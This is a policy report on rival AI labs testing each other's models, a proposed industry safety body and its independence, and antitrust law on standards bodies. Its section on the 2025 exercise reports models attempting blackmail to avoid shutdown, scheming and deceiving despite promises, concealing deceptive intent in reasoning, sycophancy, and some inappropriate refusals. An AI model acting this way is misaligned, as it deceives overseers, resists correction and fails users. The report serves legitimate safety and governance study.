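The Information first reported the new deal in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The companies had neared agreement before that summer's security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. By September, OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies because employees and others feared its AI, and The Information suggested the deal as one possible solution.

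*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short item from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), gives the fullest account of the terms, relaying The Information's unnamed sources. Earlier in 2026, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. Each would have used the other's application programming interface (API), the channel customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The agreement covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and each company promised not to keep the other's data. The item's headline describes the talks as in progress, but its text places them earlier in the year.

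The deal apparently failed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says it had reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it "for unknown reasons". The account is third-hand, since Ehsan took it from a summary of the coverage on the podcast The AI Daily Brief.

None of these accounts mentions Google, a plan to publish results or any link to SAFA. The Information reported the talks about a standards body in a different story, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI did not mention mutual testing in the remarks Claims Journal published on 15 September. The deal therefore looks like a separate project between two companies, although SAFA's planners could still adopt mutual testing as one way of supporting outside tests.

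Elon Musk had been promoting a more ambitious version. In July he proposed giving rival labs a week or two with each new model before its release. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that a rival had flagged. He repeated the idea on 15 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reported that he wanted to include xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies. He argued that labs now evaluate their own models, that competitors would raise the alarm if they found a problem, and that the tests could begin without a new regulator. Ehsan noted that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

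Testing under Musk's plan could find a fault before a model's public release, which was not possible under the lapsed deal. No source reports that OpenAI or Anthropic has accepted the plan.

On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed on how to measure this and when to slow down. They can share such data without letting each other examine their models, so this is not mutual testing.

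### The exercise of 2025

The companies published their findings on 27 August 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Fortune (2026) wrote that the labs had tested each other's models before release, but OpenAI described the models as publicly released.

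OpenAI examined four kinds of behaviour, including whether a model obeys its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The Claude models did very well on this, and both kept a password secret every time, as did o3. To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in roughly 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to harmful requests reworded as questions about the past.

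OpenAI also checked how often the models invented facts when they could not search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also invented more facts.

The last group of tests looked for scheming, in which a model breaks rules or deceives people to reach a goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 scenarios, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times per model, which is too few to rule out rare failures. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and then had a strong incentive to use it. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall.

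Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the two companies' assessments as simultaneous. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that an AI agent carried out 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 conversation turns long. Anthropic's researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand, including some in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

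Every model attempted blackmail in some of these scenarios. On most measures o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help simulated users with requests such as planning a terrorist attack or developing a biological weapon. The summary reports some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in all the models, but Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists o3 as an exception.

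Which company's models refused more often depended on the test. In OpenAI's factual tests, the Claude models did. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately about 4% of the time and Sonnet 4 less than 1%. Someone who read only one company's report could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whose models refuse too much.

Both companies admitted that their tests had serious limits. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, partly because each lab knew its own models better. Anthropic used artificial scenarios and relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the answers, and its testing software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Neither company tried to estimate how often the bad behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

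The models tested are also long out of date. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the findings appeared, and both companies have since released several newer generations. The scores can't be used to judge the models on sale now, but the tests are still the best evidence of what rivals can learn from each other.

### What a rival can and cannot add

A rival's main contribution is a different set of tests. There are so many possible test scenarios that, as Anthropic put it in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that one aim of the 2025 exercise was to expose blind spots in each company's own testing. OpenAI seems mostly to have confirmed what it already knew, since it reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally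 matched problems it was already working on. It also seems to have gained a few new ideas, because some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, covered areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities.

OpenAI also found a problem with its own tests. Its staff checked the jailbreak results by hand and concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models came from mistakes by the automated grader. In one case, Opus 4 was asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against certain tenants. It replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure because it was not a flat refusal. The grader made such mistakes with every model but more often with Claude, so testing a rival's models made the problem easier to see.

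In the scheming tests, o3 usually stated in its written reasoning that it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it went on to deceive. This difference matters to a company that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch deception, and Anthropic could not have found it by studying Opus 4 alone.

However, a test designed for one company's models can make a rival's models look better than they are. OpenAI's testers had found many of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. OpenAI acknowledged that this made Claude's strong results on conflicting instructions unsurprising. To find weaknesses specific to Claude, OpenAI would have to develop new attacks on it, which takes much more work.

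A rival's staff also have no stake in releasing the model on time, since they don't lose a bonus or a big customer if the launch slips. But their company may gain from the delay, so it is not neutral. Personal hostility between the two chief executives adds to the risk of bias. Fortune reported that Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photo at a summit. Customers might reasonably discount a harsh report from either company about the other.

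Rivals have less access to a model than its developer's own staff do. OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API, and Anthropic could not run some of its tests because OpenAI's API did not let outsiders write the beginning of a model's answer. The companies have good reason to limit access. Ehsan points to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A promise not to keep data reduces this risk, but neither company could easily check whether the other had complied.

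A tester also depends on access that its rival can withdraw. TechBriefly reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access after the 2025 exercise, citing terms that forbid customers from using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the revocation was unrelated to the exercise, so it is weak evidence of retaliation. But a lab that still needed its rival's API might hesitate to publish embarrassing results.

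The lab being tested also has a legal worry. If it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Musk said "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan thinks this makes voluntary cross-testing unstable, because the first company to accept it creates a written record of known risks, while its competitors have no such record. This could plausibly explain why the 2026 deal failed, but Ehsan has no evidence that it does.

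### Why each side might go easy

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models before every release, and each can choose to be thorough or lenient. A lenient test finds nothing. A thorough test finds a serious fault, which the tester publishes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tester then gains 2 points from winning some customers, and the other company loses 5 points from lost sales and delay.

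| | Anthropic is thorough | Anthropic is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is thorough | Each loses 3 | OpenAI gains 2; Anthropic loses 5 |
| OpenAI is lenient | OpenAI loses 5; Anthropic gains 2 | Neither gains or loses |

If they play only once, each company does 2 points better by being thorough, whatever the other does. Both would prefer that both be lenient, but neither can trust the other to be. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, except that here the public benefits when the companies fail to cooperate.

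Repeating the game changes the result. Suppose each company is lenient until the other publishes a serious fault, and thorough ever after. A company that breaks the truce gains 2 points once, then loses 3 in every later round. Let δ be the value it places on a point in the next round compared with a point now. The truce holds if the later losses are at least as large as the immediate gain:

3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 0.4

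A company would go easy on its rival's models if it cared about the next release at least 40% as much as the current one. Most companies that expect to stay in business would care that much. Each could see from the other's reports whether it was still going easy, so they would not need a secret agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been willing to criticize each other in the 2025 exercise. Anthropic published damaging findings about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI published unflattering ones about Claude. But it was a single round, and little money was at stake because the models were already on sale and soon to be replaced. A regular review just before each release would put much more at stake. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could do little for safety while making it harder for others to compete.

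Conversely, a rival might exaggerate a minor fault to delay a launch, and Musk's plan would let it do so when a delay would help it most.

### Rules that would change the result

Agreeing on the tests in advance would make both leniency and exaggeration harder. If the contract fixed the questions, settings and number of runs, a tester could not quietly choose an easy version. But developers can train for known tests, and a fixed list leaves out the unexpected ideas that make a rival useful. A sensible contract would combine fixed tests with time for the rival to search freely for problems, though the rival would still be tempted to go easy during that search.

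Compulsory publication would give testers more reason to look for faults, but it could also make a truce between the companies easier to keep. If reports stay private, a tester gains little by finding a fault and may go easy even in a single round. If they are public, customers can compare them with faults that appear later, and a tester that missed something obvious loses credibility. However, publication also makes a bad report more damaging to the company that receives it. In the game, the truce holds when δ is at least the tester's gain divided by the other company's loss. If publicity doubled the loss to 10 points and left the gain at 2, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

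The tested company must also be unable to veto the report, which may be hard to secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. They would probably be at least as guarded with a direct competitor.

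An outside referee could deal with leniency more directly by repeating some of the tests and penalising companies that had been lenient. If δ is 0.9, the truce breaks down once the average penalty for leniency exceeds 2.5 points a round. A referee who checked one report in four, and always recognised a lenient one, would need a penalty of more than 10 points, twice what a company loses from a bad report. The referee could also ask a developer to plant a known fault in a test version of its model and see whether the rival reported it. These checks would also expose a rival that exaggerated the faults it found.

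OpenAI suggested in its 2025 findings that bodies such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute could help standardise this kind of testing, and either would be a natural referee. SAFA would be a more awkward choice because two of its three planned founders would be the companies under review. Adding Google as a third tester could help a little. If Anthropic tested OpenAI, OpenAI tested Google and Google tested Anthropic, no company could directly repay its tester for leniency. But all three could still be lenient, and they would have much the same reason to be.

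## Who might run and pay for SAFA, and could it be independent of its founders?

At least six people were under discussion for SAFA's leading posts in September 2026, according to unnamed sources. No one has reported who would pay for the body, appoint its board or control its findings. Experience with auditors in other industries suggests that these arrangements will affect SAFA's independence more than its choice of chief executive will.

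### The people under discussion

The fullest list of candidates comes from The Information's report, as 李 relayed it for Wallstreetcn. The working group was considering four people for posts such as chief executive and chair, and two as scientific advisers. The list was incomplete and did not match each of the four to a particular post. 李莹, an editor at the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (not Wallstreetcn's 李), names Sriram Krishnan as a candidate for chief executive and gives the dates of his White House job. LittleSis, a database of influential people's affiliations, covers Arati Prabhakar's earlier career.

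| Person | Post discussed | Relevant history | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Chief executive | Former general partner at the venture capital firm a16z; senior White House adviser on AI, January 2025 to June 2026 | Any remaining stake in a16z's investments; recent work for the administration |
| Arati Prabhakar | A leading post | Director of the White House science office under Joe Biden; earlier roles at the military research agency DARPA, NIST and US Venture Partners | Any remaining investments |
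| Condoleezza Rice | A leading post | Secretary of state under George W. Bush | None reported |
| David Friedberg | A leading post | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist | Any investments in AI companies |
| Beth Barnes | Scientific adviser | Founder and chief executive of METR | METR could need SAFA's approval as an auditor |
| Paul Christiano | Scientific adviser | Board member of the OpenAI Foundation; adviser to CAISI | Duties to one of SAFA's founders and to a public body doing similar work |

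李莹 reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan about the top job. 李 reports that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list, and that the sources could not say whether all of them were still being considered. Both accounts can be true, since Krishnan may be one of the people the companies had approached.

No company has confirmed any of the names. The tags on the original article in The Information include Krishnan, Rice, Prabhakar and Christiano but not Friedberg or Barnes, so the evidence for those two is a little weaker. News searches up to early December found no reports that any of the six had been appointed, declined or replied publicly. People under discussion for a job seldom comment on it, so their silence doesn't suggest that recruitment has failed.

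Krishnan worked for Donald Trump, Prabhakar for Biden and Rice for Bush, which may mean the group wants a leader with access to both parties. A body without legal powers would need that access, because its test results would count in Washington only if officials trusted them. Friedberg has not held a comparable government post, but he has co-hosted the podcast *All-In* with David Sacks, the Trump adviser who prefers an industry body to direct government regulation. Barnes and Christiano would bring technical credibility in AI testing, which is not what the other four are mainly known for. These are inferences from an early list, which may include famous people who would never take the job.

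### Ties to labs, investors and CAISI

Christiano has the most direct ties to a founder. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI, and CAISI already does some of the testing that SAFA might take on. Stepping aside whenever SAFA dealt with an OpenAI model would not fully remove his conflict of interest, because OpenAI would also gain from a harsh verdict on a model from Google or Anthropic. A scientific adviser would also probably spend much of their time on rules that apply to all three companies.

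Barnes would face a different conflict of interest. METR tests frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, so SAFA would set the qualifications for organisations like it. She would advise on rules that could admit METR and exclude its competitors. She also knows from experience what testers need, which is presumably why the group thought of her.

The main question about Krishnan, Friedberg and Prabhakar is which investments they still hold. None of the accounts lists their current holdings, and having worked in venture capital does not prove that someone has a stake in a frontier lab. SAFA could require its leaders to disclose their investments and sell any that conflict with the job, though stakes in private funds can take years to sell.

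*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. If SAFA also rejected people who had worked at a lab, it would exclude Christiano and probably many of the few hundred people who test frontier models from outside the labs. If SAFA only required people to disclose their ties to labs, nearly everyone would be eligible, but the public would have to trust them to put their other loyalties aside.

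### Control of the board, the money and the findings

Representatives of the three companies have met regularly as a working group since July, 李莹 reports. Unless they hand the task to someone else, they will choose SAFA's first board and chief executive. Somebody has to make the first appointments, and even FINRA's board appoints its own public members. The power to remove directors matters at least as much as the power to appoint them. If a founder can dismiss a director after an unwelcome vote, that director is not independent, even with no past connection to the industry. SAFA could give directors fixed terms and let only their fellow directors remove them, and only for misconduct. An outside institution, such as a national academy of sciences, could make later appointments.

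The founders could also put pressure on SAFA through its budget. Suppose SAFA costs $60 million a year and the three companies split this equally (an invented example). A company angry about a test result could threaten to withhold its $20 million, and SAFA might have to dismiss staff or give way. If the founders had first put two years' spending, $120 million, into a reserve they could not take back, SAFA could cover the missing share for six years. FINRA has such reserves, as well as thousands of paying members.

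A tester needs access to the models as well as money. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that companies promise several years of both in the same agreement, so they could not quietly withdraw either one. The access would include models that a company uses internally but has not released.

Testers also need to know who owns their findings. Labs now grant access under non-disclosure agreements, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. A tester who found that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon might therefore be allowed to tell only the lab. If SAFA owned the findings, the power to withhold them would pass from the lab to SAFA's board.

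A right to publish therefore needs a separate rule, with an exception for findings that are dangerous to publish. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest making ratings public, giving the lab confidential findings, and classifying details of the most dangerous abilities. The confidential category is the most likely to be abused, since a company could call an embarrassing result a security risk and ask SAFA to keep it confidential. SAFA could allow such requests but have someone with no stake in the company decide them. The founders might resist this, because Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish.

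### The trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories in the trial hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent their report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years and could audit no more than 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate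 for filing a false report.

Factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), the working-paper version of the study, gives an estimate of about 40,000 rupees for a thorough audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample. At the lower prices, some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported. Many of the most reputable auditors had reduced or stopped their audit work.

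The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and left a modest profit. A separate technical agency repeated some of the readings on unannounced visits, and auditors knew the chance of a recheck was 20%. In the second year, their pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

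Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The reforms lowered the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reforms probably didn't work just by bringing in more honest people.

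Gujarat's auditors had to meet formal qualifications before the trial, yet nearly three in ten audits still contained this kind of false report. SAFA's qualifications could keep out incompetent auditors, but they would not remove a competent auditor's reason to please the client. The working paper also found that auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to get a factory punished. Under similar pressure, an auditor of AI companies might report minor faults accurately but be lenient about one that could delay a release.

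The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this happened because factories expected more reliable reports to reach the regulator, which could fine or close them and kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. SAFA might obtain equally honest reports but have no comparable penalty, so the trial is stronger evidence that auditors would become more truthful than that labs would make their models safer.

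The reforms came as a package, so the trial could not show how much each one contributed, though separate, non-experimental evidence suggested that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. One important difference is that in AI, a disagreement between two testing teams would be weaker evidence that the first had been too lenient. If an auditor and a second team measure the same chimney a couple of weeks apart, large and repeated gaps between their readings are suspicious. But two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model because they use different tools or because one is better at drawing out its abilities.

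### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict. They grade how likely a bond's issuer is to repay, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. An issuer that expects a low grade from one agency can try another.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts divided into slices and sold to investors. A AAA rating is supposed to mean that default is extremely unlikely, but 80% of the collateralised debt obligations that Standard & Poor's rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in the working paper by Duflo and colleagues.

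The 80% figure shows that the ratings were badly wrong, but the agencies could have misjudged the housing market even if investors had been paying them. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the effect of money. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so some people in the agency understood the risk better than its published ratings suggested.

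Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other explanations are possible, but both fit what happened in Gujarat. SAFA could apply the first finding by separating the staff who deal with members and fees from the staff who judge models.

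Later reforms mostly kept the basic arrangement. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment after a bad rating. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit that decides who may do this work and can investigate and fine them. The non-profit is probably the closest existing model for SAFA's work with auditors, although the SEC oversees it. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

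### Two designs and the evidence

The plan Hassabis published in July relied on a mostly independent board to offset the influence of industry funding. He told Axios he imagined a board with winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, alongside representatives of industry and government.

Yoshua Bengio, who has won that award, now leads research at the AI safety non-profit LawZero. Kahn reports that he called for independent audits of whether companies met the body's standards and for a clear path from voluntary to compulsory rules.

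A respected board could refuse improper requests and attract good staff. Hassabis's plan would also prevent some shopping for lenient auditors, because a single body would organise the tests. But the money would still come from the companies under review, and giving the public seats on the board doesn't settle whether a body is independent. FINRA reserves half its board seats for public members and is still accused of favouring the firms that fund it. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites. SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label, though it isn't neutral, because it advises law firms that work on securities lawsuits.

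The Council on Foreign Relations plan would go further and divide the work among separate organisations. One would write the safety specifications and take no industry money. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest pairing RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil and political rights.

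This separation addresses a problem that the Gujarat trial did not test. The government had already set the pollution limits there, so the trial tested whether auditors measured honestly against them. Under SAFA, the companies' own body would write the standard, and an honest auditor could approve a dangerous model because the standard was too weak. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, argues that the labs' expertise should inform safety rules but that developers should not write them alone. It points out that developers have weakened their safety commitments over the past year.

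The table sets both plans beside the reforms in Gujarat.

| Safeguard | Gujarat reforms | Hassabis's plan | Council on Foreign Relations plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies do not write the standard | Government set the limits | Standards body writes it; labs help design the first tests | Separate organisation with no industry money |
| Companies do not choose the tester | Random assignment | Largely, if the body runs the tests | No rule for assigning evaluators |
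| Companies do not pay the tester directly | Central fund | Industry funds the body | Source of evaluators' pay not specified |
| Someone rechecks the results | 20% chance, unannounced | Not described | Not described |
| Testers earn more for accuracy | In the second year | Not described | Not described |

The separated plan is stronger on who writes the standard than on who does the testing. If a lab could pick from several public-interest evaluators, it could pick the most lenient, and the evaluators would have a reason to compete for its favour. The plan also doesn't specify where the neutral money would come from. Governments and charities are the obvious candidates, but a government can cut a budget, and some charities that fund AI safety have ties to the labs.

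SAFA could adopt much of the Gujarat system by contract, without waiting for a law. Members would pay into a common fund, and SAFA would randomly assign each model a qualified auditor with no conflict of interest. A second team would repeat some of the tests.

SAFA would probably have to recheck a larger share of its auditors' work than Gujarat did. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who completes ten audits a year has an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI auditor who completes only three has a 49% chance. To raise that to 89%, SAFA would have to recheck slightly more than half of all audits, which would be expensive and require skilled people who are already scarce.

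The founders would also have to give up the right to choose their own auditors, and independent directors would need a veto over any attempt to take it back. The founders would find this easiest to agree to before launch, when no company knows which auditors will be hardest on its models.

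## Can competitors lawfully set safety standards together?

Competitors in the United States may set safety standards together, as long as they don't use the standards to limit competition or shut out a rival. SAFA's testing rules, its fees and any scheme for assigning auditors would be agreements among competitors, so antitrust law would apply to them. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, counts some 600 private standards organisations in the US and describes antitrust policy towards them as extremely tolerant. He prefers a well-designed standards body to legislation, which he expects to be too political and too slow.

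SAFA would be more exposed to legal challenge than most of those organisations, because its founders are among the strongest companies in their market and no federal agency would supervise it.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a shop that promises its stock to one customer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. According to Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*, most disputes under Section 1 are about whether the companies made an agreement at all, and which of two tests a court should use to judge it.

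Some agreements between competitors are illegal in themselves, or "per se". The main examples are agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the competitors cannot defend it by arguing that the prices were fair.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harms to competition against benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as better products or better-informed buyers. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

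Suppose SAFA required a hacking test that cost $2 million, and a start-up withdrew its model because it couldn't pay. The start-up would argue that the requirement had reduced buyers' choice, and SAFA could answer that buyers now knew which models resisted misuse. The start-up would have a good case if buyers could have learned just as much from a $200,000 test.

Safety is only a limited justification under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. SAFA could therefore defend a test by arguing that it helps customers compare models, but not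 by arguing that the public would be safer if the labs competed less.

The Justice Department can prosecute serious antitrust violations as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. A customer or competitor who wins a private lawsuit normally receives three times their loss in damages.

### Court cases about standards

The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival burner makers, twice refused to approve a gas burner made by Radiant Burners, a small manufacturer. Radiant Burners sued, alleging that the association's tests were not objective, that its rivals influenced them, and that the utilities then refused to supply gas for any burner without the association's seal. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proven, would violate antitrust law, and sent the case back for trial.

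The utilities' refusal did the most damage, because a gas burner is useless without gas. If SAFA refused to certify a model and did nothing else, the developer could keep selling it. The developer's position would be much more like Radiant Burners' if SAFA's members also agreed to cut it off. Google, for example, runs a cloud service through which other developers sell their models. An agreement to remove every uncertified model from such services would carry a serious legal risk.

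Hovenkamp describes the Supreme Court of the 1960s as extremely suspicious of private safety standards, whereas today's courts apply the rule of reason to any genuine standard. His main example is *Eliason*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a sanitation foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. A manufacturer that failed to get approval had to show that the foundation had treated it worse than its competitors, or that the scheme as a whole was clearly unreasonable. A lab that failed a SAFA test would face the same burden, and would probably lose if the founders' models had passed the same test under the same conditions.

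*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel had won an important customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible for the part of the engineering society's boiler code that covered these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman wrote the reply, which suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers.

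The Supreme Court held the society liable, although its leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it. The two men had acted with the society's apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would push standards bodies to police their own volunteers. SAFA would probably depend heavily on engineers from the labs, since few other people have the expertise. If an OpenAI employee on a SAFA committee wrote an informal note casting doubt on a competitor's model, SAFA might have to pay for the damage. It could reduce this risk by letting only its own staff interpret the rules, and by requiring each interpretation to be written down and checked by a second person.

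In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code written by the National Fire Protection Association. They recruited about 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and told them how to vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers broke none of the association's rules but still subverted its process. Hovenkamp notes that the association later reversed itself under threat of an antitrust suit and plastic conduit is now common.

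The steel makers also argued that trying to influence the code was a form of lobbying the government, which antitrust law does not punish, since many states and cities routinely turned the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in the result. The three founders of SAFA would not need to recruit anyone to control a vote. They may hope that Congress will one day adopt SAFA's standards, but that hope would not protect them if they manipulated a vote now.

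### The 2004 Act

Congress responded to the risk of such lawsuits with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The Act protects an organisation that develops voluntary consensus standards and whose procedures have five features:

- openness to interested parties
- a balance of interests
- due process, which includes notice and a fair chance to object
- a way to appeal
- consensus, meaning general agreement after an attempt to resolve objections, though not necessarily a unanimous vote

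A body that qualifies gains two main protections. Courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff cannot argue that the work is automatically illegal. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work, a plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and costs. The protections also cover certifying products against the standard, but not fixing prices, dividing markets or exchanging commercial information that the standard does not require.

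SAFA as reported might not qualify. Three large developers writing rules for the whole industry would not represent a balance of interests, and the accounts of the plan mention no appeals process. SAFA could balance interests by giving votes to customers, smaller developers and independent scientists, and it could set up an appeals panel. These changes would take time, and the founders would lose some of the speed and control that a small group allows.

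Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain exposed to triple damages even if SAFA qualified as a standards organisation, because Congress excluded participants from the definition. A separate clause leaves participants' liability unchanged if they stand to benefit directly from the standard. The exclusion makes sense because, in the earlier cases, individual companies had misused a standards body for their own ends. If a biased SAFA test cost a rival $100 million, SAFA would owe at most about $100 million, plus interest and costs, but the founders who had rigged the test could owe $300 million.

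An older part of the same body of law does protect companies directly. Firms that register a joint research venture with the two agencies are also judged under the rule of reason and are liable only for single damages. Such ventures can include experiments and testing, so the labs could develop safety tests together this way. The protection would not cover an agreement to slow down, since the law generally excludes promises to restrict the members' other research.

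### What supervision by the SEC changed

Three Supreme Court cases about the securities industry show how much an overseer can matter. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer. It gave him no notice, hearing or explanation. Without the lines, he could not get the fast price quotations he needed to trade.

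The exchange argued that antitrust law could not apply because federal law required it to regulate its members. The Court ruled for Silver. It noted that the SEC had no power to review this kind of decision, so if antitrust law did not apply either, nobody could have stopped the exchange from abusing its power. The Court also faulted the exchange for denying him a hearing. SAFA would be in a weaker position than the exchange, since no statute requires it to regulate anyone. It should at least tell a developer why it has refused a certificate and let the developer reply.

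The Court reached the opposite result in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975). Stock exchanges had fixed the commissions that brokers charged, which would normally be plain price-fixing. But Congress had given the SEC power over commission rates, and the SEC had actively used it, so the Court held that antitrust law did not apply. On the same day, it shielded some rules of NASD, FINRA's predecessor, from antitrust law for similar reasons.

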